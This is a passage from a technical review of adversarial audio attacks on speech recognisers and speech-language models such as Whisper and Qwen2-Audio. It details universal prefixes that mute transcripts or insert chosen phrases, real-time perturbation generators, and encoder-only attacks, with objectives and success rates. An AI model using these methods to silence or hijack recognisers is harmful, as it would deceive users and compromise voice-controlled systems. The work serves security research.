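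The break-even point depends just as much on the choice of $K$. Carlini and Wagner spent most of their steps making working perturbations quieter, which Lu and colleagues did not attempt. In Du and colleagues' similar attack on DeepSpeech, every recording reached its short target within 94 steps. With $K=94$, the break-even point would rise to about 545,000 recordings.

Failures also raise the break-even point. A prefix that works on 36% of recordings, as on RNN-T, must be used nearly three times as often to produce the same number of successes as one that always works. If separate attacks always worked, the break-even point would rise from 10,240 to about 28,000.

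Olivier and Raj provide a closer comparison because they attacked Whisper's language detector with both a universal perturbation and separate ones for each recording. Training the universal perturbation took 140,000 passes (70 sentences, 2,000 times each). The separate attack took 30 steps per recording, so the universal one needs less computation only beyond about 4,700 recordings. The universal perturbation raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language tested, at an SNR of almost 40 dB. The separate attacks did more damage even though they were quieter, at 45 dB. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on fine-tuned recognisers, describes universal attacks in general as trading effectiveness on each recording for scale.

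### Muting Whisper with the end-of-text token

A much cheaper universal attack asks only for silence. If the end-of-text token comes first, Whisper's transcript is empty and the decoder never gets to the speaker's words. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a prefix to make this happen. The objective was

$$\max_{\delta}\;\prod_{j=1}^{J} P\bigl(y_1=\text{end of text}\mid \delta\oplus x^{(j)}\bigr),$$

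where $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(J)}$ are the training recordings.

Olivier and Raj found the first token the hardest to change, but here it is the only one the attacker needs to change. The loss therefore has a single term and teacher forcing creates no mismatch, as in Olivier and Raj's attack on the language detector.

Raina and colleagues trained a separate prefix for each of eight versions of Whisper, from tiny to medium, using 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings. Each prefix lasted 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. With Whisper's usual beam search, the prefixes muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of new LibriSpeech recordings, while random noise of the same length muted none.

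The recordings that the prefix failed to mute were mostly long. For Whisper medium, their transcripts would normally have averaged 43 words, against 17 for the other recordings. The prefix still shortened them to 25 words on average, almost entirely because the model left words out.

Raina and colleagues also used the size of the gradient to measure how strongly the first token depended on each part of the audio. On Whisper tiny, the gradient was 835 for the prefix and 5 for the speech when the attack worked, and 101 and 192 when it failed. This fits Lu and colleagues' attention map for LAS, although the evidence here comes from a prefix. A gradient shows only the effect of very small changes, so it can't prove that the speech had no effect on the decoder.

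Unlike most work in this field, the paper reports training time. The number of passes below is the number of training recordings multiplied by the number of epochs.

| Version of Whisper | Times through the training set | Passes | Hours on an A100 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 40 | 115,000 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Base | 40 | 115,000 | 0.92 | 0.029 |
| Small | 120 | 344,000 | 2.6 | 0.027 |
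| Medium | 160 | 458,000 | 8.4 | 0.066 |

For the base models, Raina and colleagues had to try two or three random starting sounds before they found an attack sound that was strong enough. If the table gives the time for one run, the total time for those models was two or three times as long.

The 8.4 hours of training for Whisper medium is as long as about 20 of Olivier and Raj's targeted attacks at 25 minutes each, or about 250 of their untargeted attacks at two minutes each. Measured in passes, the training equals 229 targeted attacks of 2,000 steps. This number is higher because each pass took 0.066 seconds in the universal training and 0.75 seconds in the targeted attack. Batches of four and a one-token target explain some of that gap. The training probably also used lower precision, because an A100 running at its rated speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would need more than 0.066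 seconds per pass for this model.

These comparisons favour the universal prefix because the separate attacks had harder goals. Forcing an empty transcript on a single recording should take far fewer than 2,000 steps. If it took 30, as the attack on the language detector did, a prefix for Whisper medium would have to be used about 15,000 times before it saved any passes. None of these studies measured how many steps a separate muting attack on Whisper takes.

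Raina and colleagues still used less than a hundredth of Lu and colleagues' minimum number of passes to learn a prefix, although Whisper medium has about 75 times as many parameters as LAS. They also used a hundredth as many training recordings and found no sign of overfitting, in which a prefix works on the training recordings but not on new ones. They attribute this to the prefix having only 10,240 values to learn. Much of Lu and colleagues' computation may therefore have been unnecessary for short targets.

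### Letting a few words through

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make the muting prefix quieter and shorter. They first kept the original objective and lowered the maximum amplitude. At a quarter of Raina and colleagues' maximum, a reduction of 12 dB, the prefix still muted every test recording on Whisper tiny.en and 98% on small.en, both English-only models. At an eighth, it muted 74% and 9%, respectively.

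They then relaxed the objective. Instead of requiring the end-of-text token in first place, the new loss rewards it at any of the first few positions:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{t=1}^{m_j}\log P\bigl(y_t=\text{end of text}\mid \delta\oplus x^{(j)},\,y^{(j)}_{<t}\bigr)$$

Here $m_j$ is the smaller of a fixed number of tokens and the length of the transcript, and $y^{(j)}_{<t}$ denotes the transcript's tokens before position $t$. Wong and Shen call the result partial suppression because a few words may appear before the transcript ends. Like Olivier and Raj's extra weight on the first token, the change adds almost no computation per step.

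On tiny.en, the relaxed objective helped with a 0.3-second prefix, emptying 88% of transcripts compared with 38% for the original objective at the same amplitude. With a 0.2-second prefix it did worse, emptying 6% compared with 22%.

The evidence that it allows a quieter prefix is weak. Wong and Shen report a word error rate of 97% on tiny.en at a sixteenth of the amplitude Raina and colleagues used. But only 9% of transcripts were empty, the average length fell by only a tenth, and a separate measure of similarity to the correct text fell only slightly. Those figures are hard to reconcile with almost every word being wrong.

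On small.en, the relaxed attack emptied no transcripts at 0.4 seconds, while the original emptied 95%. Wong and Shen say that the relaxed attack's training had not converged. They limited each run to 45 minutes on one A40 graphics card, with 500 training recordings, and ran most settings only once. The experiment therefore can't show whether the relaxed attack was harder to optimise or only needed more time. It does show that a less demanding goal doesn't always take less computation to reach.

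### Inserting a phrase or replacing the transcript

In *GhostPrefix*, the broadest test of prefixes so far, Liu and colleagues attacked 13 open models. Five use CTC, and the other eight produce text autoregressively: six versions of Whisper and two models from Meta's Omnilingual ASR family whose decoders resemble a language model.

One version of the attack inserts a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript and leaves the rest unchanged. The target for each training recording is the phrase followed by the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording, so the loss penalises any change to that transcript. Another version replaces the whole transcript with a fixed sentence, and the decoder has to produce the end-of-text token immediately after it.

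Phrase insertion succeeded 97.6% of the time on average. The average for replacing the transcript is 93.4% in the paper's text, but the paper's individual results average 94.4%. The table averages the results for each type of model. Errors in the rest of the transcript are measured against the recogniser's output without an attack.

| Type of model | Phrase inserted | Errors in the rest of the transcript | Transcript replaced |
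|---|---|---|---|
| CTC (5 models) | 98.0% | 2.9% | no results |
| Omnilingual ASR with autoregressive decoder (2 models) | nearly 100% | 2.1% | 91.6% |
| Whisper (6 models) | 96.4% | 15.1% | 95.4% |

The 98% success on CTC models came from an easier task than the one set by Lu and colleagues, whose CTC model resisted nearly every targeted attack. To insert a phrase, the prefix only has to make its own frames spell out the phrase, and a CTC model transcribes the following speech as usual. Lu and colleagues wanted "thank you" to be the entire transcript, so their prefix also had to make the model output blanks for every later frame of speech.

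The low error rate in the rest of the CTC transcripts supports this explanation, because it shows that the prefix affects little beyond its own part of the output. Whisper's decoder takes the inserted phrase as input when it transcribes the speaker's words, and errors in those words are about five times as frequent as in the CTC transcripts.

Liu and colleagues published whole-transcript results only for the eight autoregressive models. They attribute the attack's success on those models to early stopping, which CTC models don't have, and don't say whether they tried the same attack on a CTC model and failed. Their 97.6% therefore shows that prefixes can add text to a CTC transcript, but it doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' finding about replacing the transcript.

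*Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Automatic Speech Recognition* reports a universal attack that makes CTC models output a chosen phrase. The attack adds the perturbation to the speech instead of playing it first, and the perturbation also produces the phrase when played alone. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the attack's SNR at −21.8 dB, which means the perturbation had about twelve times the amplitude of the speech. A sound that loud can override each frame directly, which gets around CTC's resistance, but the recording no longer sounds like the original.

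The third version in *GhostPrefix* is untargeted and pushes the encoder's output away from its normal values, without using the decoder. The word error rate was between 99.7% and 103.4% on every version of Whisper. Deleting every word would give exactly 100%, so many of these transcripts may have been empty or nearly empty. On the two Omnilingual models, the rate reached 151% and 181%, which requires many invented words.

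Liu and colleagues trained 29 prefixes on one graphics card, going through LibriSpeech's development recordings up to 75 times for each prefix. They don't report the running time. If they used the same 2,864 recordings as Raina and colleagues, each prefix took at most 215,000 passes. That equals about 107 separate attacks of 2,000 steps for each prefix, or about 3,100 for all 29.

### A separate prefix for every target

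The 29 prefixes cover only one phrase and one replacement sentence per model, plus the untargeted attack. An attacker who wants a different sentence has to train again. With $R$ different targets, the offline computation becomes roughly $R\times T$, and each target must be used on enough recordings for training to take less computation than attacking each recording separately. With Carlini and Wagner's method, the attacker can pick a new phrase for each recording without extra computation.

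Universal prefixes are therefore best suited to goals that stay the same for every recording, such as muting or forcing a translation. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) made Whisper medium translate speech into English when its operator had asked it to transcribe. They used the model's own translation of each training recording as the target, so the same prefix produces a different output for each recording. The attack tended to work completely or not at all, and very few French recordings came out as a mixture of French and English.

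The same sound can have different effects on different speech. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, trained a prefix to mute Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, only when the speaker spoke Chinese. The prefix muted the model on 93% of Chinese recordings and none of the English ones, though the error rate on the English recordings rose from 5.6% to 14.9%.

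### Loudness and length

The more a stored sound has to achieve, the longer or louder it has to be.

In Raina and Gales's study of French recordings, a faint prefix of 0.64 seconds switched about 43% of transcripts to English. Raising the prefix's amplitude limit tenfold increased this to 62%. Reaching 98% took a prefix of more than five seconds and an amplitude limit ten times higher again. On the usual scale, an ordinary audio file holds samples from −1 to 1. The highest limit is outside that range, so it hardly restricted the sound.

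Larger models also needed longer prefixes. Ma and colleagues could not mute Qwen2-Audio at all with a 0.64-second prefix, which had been enough for Whisper medium. With 1.6 seconds they muted 96% of recordings, and with 3.2 seconds nearly all. On Granite-Speech, another speech language model, a 3.2-second prefix muted 98.5% of recordings under greedy decoding but only 46% under beam search, whose settings favoured longer outputs. Doubling the prefix to 6.4 seconds raised the beam search figure to 81%.

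A prefix must also have a minimum length to insert a phrase. When Liu and colleagues shortened their prefixes from one second to half a second, the success rate fell from 94% to 8% on one CTC model and from 93% to 8% on Whisper large-v3-turbo. At a quarter of a second, almost none worked on any of the four models they tested.

Listeners can hear a prefix in the gap before the speaker begins. Raina and colleagues expected theirs to sound like static and did not run a listening test. Liu and colleagues shaped some of their prefixes to resemble everyday background sounds, and trained these on simulated rooms. Twenty listeners, who had not been told that some of the clips were attacks, rated these prefixes between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds.

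Universal perturbations added to the speech can be much more intrusive. Sun and colleagues designed one to confuse a speech recogniser and a speaker-identification system at once, and included a penalty for exceeding the hearing threshold. The perturbation still had more than twice the amplitude of the speech (an SNR of −7 dB), and the resulting audio scored 1.6 out of 5 on an automatic measure of sound quality. It changed at least half the characters in every transcript from Whisper small. Part of the damage may come from loudness alone, since Olivier and Raj found that plain white noise as loud as the speech gave Whisper small a word error rate of 52%.

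### Transfer to other recordings and other models

A stored sound is useful only if it works beyond its training data, and these prefixes generally work on new recordings. Raina and colleagues trained them on audiobooks, yet they muted at least 92% of recordings from talks, broadcasts and volunteers' speech on all eight versions of Whisper. Switching Whisper from transcription to translation was a bigger obstacle. The prefix for the tiny version still muted at least 94% of recordings in four languages, but the prefix for the medium version muted between 11% (French) and 51% (German).

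The muting prefixes did not transfer between models. Raina and colleagues tried the prefix for Whisper tiny on three larger versions and the prefix for medium on three smaller ones, and muted no recordings in any of the six tests. Wong and Shen got the same result between tiny.en and small.en with both of their objectives.

Raina and colleagues suggest that this happens because the end-of-text token has no real sound, so each version of Whisper can learn a different internal representation of it. A word such as "zoo", by contrast, has the same sound whichever model is trained on it, so different models learn to represent it in similar ways.

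They tested the idea by comparing the token's position relative to ordinary words in pairs of models. The comparison explains only part of the result. In four of the six pairs of multilingual models, the positions were similar enough by their threshold for a shared muting sound to exist, but a prefix trained on one model still failed on the other.

Training on several models together helped a little. One prefix trained on tiny.en, base.en and small.en muted 98% of recordings on tiny.en, 99% on base.en and none on small.en. Each additional model adds forward and backward passes to every training step, so the attacker does more computation for a sound that may still work on only some of the models.

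Louder, untargeted perturbations transfer better. The sound that Neekhara and colleagues made for DeepSpeech also succeeded on 42% of recordings with a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network, and on 63% when they made it about 2.5 dB louder. Sun and colleagues' perturbation, trained on Whisper small, worked on every test recording with DeepSpeech 2. Liu and colleagues trained each prefix on the model they meant to attack, and did not test the prefixes on systems whose weights the attacker cannot see.

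## Networks that generate a perturbation in a single pass

A universal perturbation is the same sound for every speaker and sentence. A perturbation generator also requires heavy computation in advance, but it then produces a separate perturbation for each recording in one forward pass, without gradients or access to the victim model.

### Training through a frozen recogniser

Let $G_\theta$ be a generator with weights $\theta$. For an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for weights that make the correct transcript improbable on average over a training set:

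$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[L\bigl(f(x+G_\theta(x)),\,y\bigr)\bigr]\quad\text{with a limit on the loudness of } G_\theta(x)$$

In each training step, the generator produces a perturbation for a recording, and the software scales it to the permitted loudness and adds it to the speech. The recogniser processes the sum. The gradient of the loss then passes back through the recogniser to the samples of the perturbation $\delta=G_\theta(x)$, and from there into the generator:

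$$\nabla_\theta L=\Bigl(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial\theta}\Bigr)^{\top}\nabla_\delta L$$

The factor $\nabla_\delta L$ is the same gradient that PGD computes at every step to improve the perturbation for one recording. Here it changes the generator's weights, so what works on one recording also affects the perturbation generated for the next. The recogniser's weights stay fixed, which is why researchers call it frozen.

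One training pass takes about as much computation as one PGD step plus a forward and backward pass through the generator, which is often much smaller than the recogniser under attack.

*Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example for audio, the fast audio adversarial perturbation generator (FAPG). It produced perturbations up to 214 times as fast as existing attacks, with a high success rate. This comparison covers only generation time, not training. A variant, UAPG, builds on the same generator to produce a universal perturbation.

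Both versions aim to make a classifier mislabel a clip, and neither attacked open-ended transcription. A classifier assigns each clip one label from a fixed list, such as which of ten command words it contains. With ten labels, a generator would have ten possible targets to learn, and each attack would have to change only one decision.

### Disrupting speech before hearing it

A generator that needs the complete recording is no use against live speech, because the recogniser has already received the words by the time the recording is complete. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) trained a network to compute the perturbation before the words are spoken. It takes a spectrogram of the last two seconds of speech and generates half a second of sound for a loudspeaker to play half a second later. This delay leaves time for recording, computing and playback.

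The network does not predict the coming words. It learns a sound that disrupts many of the ways the speech might continue. In training, the perturbation computed from earlier audio meets the speech that actually followed:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(f(x_t+G_\theta(x_{t-r-d})),\,y_t\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the speech up to time $t$, $r$ is the length of the perturbation and $d$ is the delay. Speech datasets rarely mark when each word occurs, so Chiquier and colleagues could compute the loss only for a whole recording. They therefore had to generate perturbations for all of it before computing each gradient. Training took about two days on eight consumer graphics cards.

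The attack was tested on DeepSpeech, with each sample of the perturbation limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude. The paper compares the result to the sound of a quiet air conditioner.

| Attack on DeepSpeech, same loudness limit | Audio available to the attack | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% |
| White noise | none | 12.8% |
| PGD on past audio, applied to later speech | past only | 20.5% |
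| Neural Voice Camouflage | past only | 80.2% |
| PGD on the complete recording | all of it | 100.9% |

PGD does badly on live speech because it fits the perturbation to sounds that have already passed. Even the 20.5% overstates its performance, because the experiment did not include PGD's processing delay. PGD needed at least 3.13 seconds to process two seconds of audio, while the generator took 0.014 seconds.

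The perturbations also depended on the speaker's words. When Chiquier and colleagues swapped perturbations between recordings, the WER fell to 35.0%. About a third of the added errors remained, so the perturbations partly worked as a universal perturbation would. Long words were generally easier to disrupt than short, common ones such as "the" and "our". People who transcribed the attacked speech made only 4% more errors than on clean speech.

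Chiquier and colleagues also played the attack through loudspeakers in two real spaces, but published only a few example transcripts and no error rates. *VSMask* (2023) also uses real-time prediction, but against voice synthesis instead of transcription.

### Adding a language model's guess

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to give the generator better information about what comes next. Their attack, Semantic Gambit, processes a prefix of one to four seconds, waits up to one second, and then perturbs only the next three seconds of the recording.

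The victim is the large version of Wav2Vec 2.0, a transformer encoder with CTC output. The attack first transcribes the prefix with this model. Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, then continues the text by up to 15 tokens, about three seconds of speech. The generator, which has 7.3 million parameters, receives acoustic features of the prefix together with the transcript and its predicted continuation, both spelled out letter by letter. Two self-attention layers let the audio and text influence each other, a second stage condenses the result into 16 vectors, and the last layers turn those into a waveform.

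Xie and colleagues trained a separate generator for each combination of prefix length and delay, going through 28,539 LibriSpeech recordings four times. With a one-second prefix and no delay, the attack raised the WER from 2.05% to 35.63% at an SNR of 20 dB.

A live attack could not reach that figure with the same software, because the setting without delay assumes that the perturbation starts the instant the prefix ends. The complete process took 663 milliseconds on average on an A100: 6 to transcribe the prefix, 654 for the language model and 3 for the generator. Only the longest delay tested, one second, allows enough time for this, and with that delay the WER was between 11% and 19%, depending on the length of the prefix.

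The table averages the published results over the four prefix lengths.

| Attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 (2% without attack) | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same generator without text | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Same generator with the true next words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage, rebuilt for this victim | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
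| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

With no delay, text input raises the average from 15.6% to 27.9%. A generator without text does not have to wait for a language model. It averages 15.6% if it starts within a few milliseconds, and 17.1% if recording and playback delay it by half a second. Semantic Gambit averages 17.0% at the delay it needs. On this hardware, the time spent running the language model cancels nearly all of the gain from text, though a faster language model could change that.

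It is also unclear what the language model's guess contributes, because the version without text lacks both the guess and the transcript of the prefix. If the generator used the guess to anticipate particular words, the true words should have worked better, but with no delay they did much worse. Xie and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from having text input at all, whether or not the guess is correct. They don't report training a generator on unrelated text, which would help test this.

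Some of the differences may be due to chance in training. Xie and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test sentences but not for variation between training runs. With a one-second prefix, the version without text did better after a half-second delay (19.6%) than with no delay (15.2%), although a longer delay should make the task harder. The evidence that text helps is strongest for the short prefix without delay, where three other generator designs that also received text reached 22–28%.

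The paper's abstract describes its best result, 35.6%, as a threefold improvement on the previous streaming attack. The baseline is the 12.2% reached by Xie and colleagues' rebuilt version of Neural Voice Camouflage, which at another setting reached only 2.2%, barely more than on clean speech. Chiquier and colleagues' original attack raised the WER of a Wav2Vec 2.0 model from 3.8% to 28.0% without any training on that model. The original perturbed most of each recording instead of three seconds, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the rebuilt version may understate how effective the older method is.

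All the Semantic Gambit experiments added the perturbation digitally. Xie and colleagues also set its loudness from the actual energy of the speech in the window, which a live attacker would have to estimate from the prefix. They found that estimating the energy would typically shift the SNR by only 1.3 dB. The attacker's microphone also picks up the perturbation once it starts playing, which is a harder problem because the attacker no longer hears clean speech. The experiments stop after one window.

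### The computation a generator saves

| Attack | Computation in advance | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps (Chiquier and colleagues' baseline) | none | at least 3.13 s for two seconds of audio |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | about 384 GPU-hours | 0.014 s for each half-second of sound |
| Semantic Gambit | 15.5 GPU-hours | 0.66 s for three seconds of sound |
| Semantic Gambit's generator without text | 1.4 GPU-hours | about 0.003 s for three seconds of sound |

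The rows come from different graphics cards, so only large differences are meaningful. Neural Voice Camouflage needs four passes to cover two seconds of audio, which take 0.056 seconds in total, about 1/56 of PGD's time. If the timings come from a card like those used in training, the same break-even calculation as for universal perturbations suggests that the time saved would offset the training time after roughly 450,000 two-second clips, or 250 hours of speech.

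Semantic Gambit probably saves no time over its own PGD baseline. A forward pass through Wav2Vec 2.0 took about 6 milliseconds. If a backward pass takes about as long, 40 gradient steps take around half a second, which is less time than the language model takes. The attack's advantage is that it can act on speech that nobody has spoken yet. Without text, the generator would break even after about 10,000 recordings.

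The language model also accounts for most of the training time. Training took 15.5 GPU-hours with it and 3.2 for the version that uses the true next words instead. In the published algorithm, the language model produces a new guess for every recording on each of the four passes through the data, although the prefix and both models stay the same. An attacker could cut the total to about six GPU-hours by storing the guesses from the first pass.

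### Why 40 steps of PGD are not a ceiling

Xie and colleagues include PGD as an upper benchmark because it has the complete recording and the correct transcript. Yet Semantic Gambit was more effective in 11 of the 12 combinations of prefix and delay. With a one-second prefix and no delay, it reached 35.6%, compared with 17.0% for PGD. They conclude that the language model's prediction makes up for the audio that the generator lacks.

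PGD's 17.0% measures how well this particular run searched, not the most harm an attack could do. Both attacks change the same three seconds at the same SNR, so PGD could in principle have found any perturbation that the generator produced. The most damaging perturbation within these limits must do at least as much harm as the generator's.

The run had 40 steps, each a fifth of the maximum perturbation size, and Xie and colleagues don't report longer runs or other step sizes. In other papers, gradient attacks did far more damage to Wav2Vec 2.0. Chiquier and colleagues reached a WER of 94.5% on their version with a short PGD run over the complete recording. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked a large Wav2Vec 2.0 model trained on the same data as Semantic Gambit's victim model. They ran 10,000 steps at 30 dB, less than a third of the amplitude that Xie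 and colleagues allowed. The model got every word of the original sentence wrong by their capped measure, and its output matched 88% of a randomly chosen target sentence.

Those attacks covered whole recordings, so their error rates would be higher in any case. With a one-second prefix, Xie and colleagues' three-second window covers roughly a third of the speech, judging by how many test recordings remain at each minimum length. Getting every word in the window wrong would give a WER of about 33%. PGD reached half of that, while Semantic Gambit slightly exceeded 33%, which requires extra words or errors outside the window.

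Missing information is also a poor explanation for the ranking, because the generator without text beat PGD in 8 of the 12 settings. In Chiquier and colleagues' experiment, PGD on the complete recording beat the generator, as expected.

The loss may be one reason for PGD's weakness. Both attacks maximise the CTC loss, which can keep rising as a single word becomes less probable, while the WER counts that word as one error. PGD may have used its steps on a few words in each recording. A generator has to find changes that work on thousands of recordings, which may favour sounds that disrupt speech more broadly. A simple test would be to start PGD from the generator's output and see whether gradient steps improve on it.

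Olivier and Raj compared architectures and warned against judging robustness by one attack, because the ranking of attacks changed considerably from model to model. They ran PGD for 100 steps and Carlini and Wagner's attack for 5,000. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the exact target on every recording for all three versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 they tested, at an average SNR of 32–35 dB.

### From CTC models to Whisper

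Xie and colleagues tested their perturbations on models the generator was not trained on. On HuBERT, another transformer encoder with CTC output, the WER rose from 2% to 11.3% on average and 19.1% at most. On Whisper small, it averaged 4.4%, compared with about 4% on clean speech. The median error rate within the perturbed three seconds was zero.

Training the generator on HuBERT instead, giving it the true next words, or using a universal perturbation made little difference. No version raised Whisper's word error rate above 5.3%.

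Xie and colleagues suggest three reasons. Whisper's encoder combines the damaged passage with clean speech on both sides, its decoder can fill gaps using patterns learned from text, and its input is a spectrogram, while the other two models take the waveform. They did not test these explanations separately.

The result is weak evidence of how well Whisper would resist a generator trained against it. Olivier and Raj raised the WER of the Whisper models by 35 to 89 percentage points with PGD at 40 dB, a tenth of the amplitude that Xie and colleagues used. Their attack perturbed the whole recording and computed its gradients through Whisper. Xie and colleagues did not train a generator through Whisper, and they leave open whether any generator could work against both types of model, perhaps by training on both at once.

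Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) got better transfer in *Whispering Under the Eaves* by adding the perturbation to an encoded form of the speech. Their system, AudioShield, uses an autoencoder to turn the speaker's voice into a compact set of numbers, adds a universal perturbation that is the same for everyone, and decodes the result into sound. Each use therefore takes a single pass through the autoencoder.

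By Jin and colleagues' measure, AudioShield protected speech more than 75% of the time against seven recognisers, two of which used large language models. The software has to process the voice before it enters the call, so it doesn't need to predict speech it hasn't yet received. During training, the researchers pushed a surrogate model's transcripts towards a chosen text because this improved transfer to other models, but in use any wrong transcript counts as a success.

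### Chosen transcripts from an autoregressive model

As of December 2026, no published generator appears to produce, in a single pass, a perturbation that makes an autoregressive transformer output a chosen transcript. FAPG attacks classifiers, and Neural Voice Camouflage and Semantic Gambit are untargeted attacks trained on CTC models. Attackers who want chosen text from an autoregressive decoder still optimise the perturbation. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, sums teacher-forced losses for the same message in several languages so that one perturbation can work whichever language the system translates into.

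A generator for this task would need the target text $y'$ as a second input:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'}\Bigl[-\sum_{i}\ln P\bigl(y'_i\mid y'_{<i},\,x+G_\theta(x,y')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The main obstacle would probably be getting a network to learn the task at all, not the amount of computation. Semantic Gambit's training used about 114,000 passes through the victim model. Raina and colleagues trained their muting prefix for Whisper medium at 0.066 seconds per pass. At that speed, 114,000 passes would take about two hours, and ten times as many would take less than a day.

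An untargeted generator has the same aim for every recording, while a targeted one has to learn a different perturbation for every combination of speech and target. Suppose that it gets each token right with a probability of 95%, given that the earlier ones are right. A ten-token target then comes out complete only

$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$$

of the time. The same generator would look nearly perfect by the average accuracy per token.

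Autoregressive decoding makes such mistakes more damaging, especially when they affect the first token. The perturbation also has to make the decoder stop after the target, even though the audio contains more of the speaker's words. Changing three seconds of a longer recording, as Semantic Gambit does, might leave too much clean speech for the decoder to stop there.

If an attack is computed separately for each recording and the recogniser outputs a wrong word, the next gradient step adjusts the perturbation to make that word less likely. The attacker can continue until the whole sentence matches the target. A generator produces its perturbation in a single pass, so it can't use the recogniser's output to correct errors.

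The task would be much easier for a generator limited to a short list of sentences. Liu and colleagues' universal prefixes replace Whisper's transcript with one fixed sentence about 95% of the time, without adapting to the recording. A generator that did adapt might achieve the same result with a quieter or shorter sound.

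## Attacks that use only the encoder, or a stand-in for the victim

Training a perturbation generator requires a gradient through the complete victim model at every step, as do training most universal prefixes and most attacks on single recordings. An attacker can avoid this by computing gradients through the encoder alone, or by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model and hoping that it also works on the victim. Both approaches are also open to attackers who don't have all of the victim's weights.

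### Aiming at the encoder's output

A decoder receives the sound only through the encoder's vectors. If a perturbed recording produced exactly the same vectors as a recording of someone saying "unlock the door", the decoder would output the same text for both.

In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper attack Qwen2-Audio, which connects the encoder of Whisper large-v3 to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the language model's. An attacker might have this access if a company built a private product around a public encoder.

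The attack starts with a synthetic recording of the target phrase. The encoder processes it once and produces a vector $B_t$ at each of $P$ positions. The attacker then looks for a universal perturbation that moves the vectors $A_t$ of any recording towards them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P}\left(1-\frac{\langle A_t,B_t\rangle}{\lVert A_t\rVert_2\,\lVert B_t\rVert_2}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss therefore reaches zero only if the vectors point in the same direction at every position. The calculation doesn't use the language model, so the attacker avoids running its forward and backward passes and saves the memory for both.

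Ziv and colleagues measured the saving by running their attack and an end-to-end attack for 1,000 iterations each on the same graphics card, an RTX 6000 Ada. The end-to-end attack minimises the teacher-forced loss through the whole model.

| 1,000 iterations | Whole model | Encoder only |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 min 28 s | 2 min 2 s |
| Peak memory | 15.5 GB | 7.8 GB |
| Iterations per second | 2.2 | 8.2 |

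Leaving out the language model made each iteration 3.7 times as fast and halved memory use. The full attack ran for 30,000 iterations, which at these speeds would take about an hour with the encoder alone and 3.7 hours with the whole model.

An iteration in the benchmark probably covers a single recording, though this is not entirely clear. Both attacks added up the gradients from 64 recordings before each update. If each benchmark iteration covered all 64, the encoder would have to perform about 2,600 trillion operations per second, several times what the card can deliver in ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. If each iteration of the full attack covered 64 recordings, however, the attack would take 65 hours instead of one.

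The benchmark also measures only the speed of an iteration. Ziv and colleagues give no success rate for the end-to-end attack, so it may need fewer iterations than the encoder-only attack to work equally well. One reason to expect this is that many different sets of encoder vectors lead to the same transcript, and an end-to-end attack can use whichever is easiest to reach. The encoder-only loss has a single target, the encoding of one synthetic voice speaking at a particular speed.

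### Why the right vectors may give the wrong words

The attack still succeeded on most recordings. Ziv and colleagues used LibriSpeech to train a separate perturbation for each of three phrases. They tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from another part of LibriSpeech and 1,000 from each of two other collections. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the phrase exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing.

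| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Telephone-style speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| One-second keywords | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same amplitude limit never produced any of the phrases.

"Hey Qwen" had the lowest success rate, even though the scoring for that phrase also accepted spellings such as "Quinn". If the decoder spells the name differently, further optimisation of the encoder's output won't correct it, because even a perfect match with the target vectors can only produce what the decoder would write for the synthetic recording.

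An imperfect match creates another difficulty, because the loss gives every position the same weight. Suppose that Whisper's encoder produces 1,500 vectors, of which 50 contain the target phrase and the rest silence. The similarities in this example are invented:

| | Similarity at 50 speech positions | Similarity at 1,450 silent positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.033 |
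| Perturbation B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.040 |

Perturbation A has the lower loss, but it would probably fail because its speech vectors are far from the target. A teacher-forced loss would reveal this, since the target words would have low probabilities. It would also let the attacker weight the first token more heavily, as Olivier and Raj did for Whisper. An attacker who uses only the encoder can't tell which errors affect the decoder's output.

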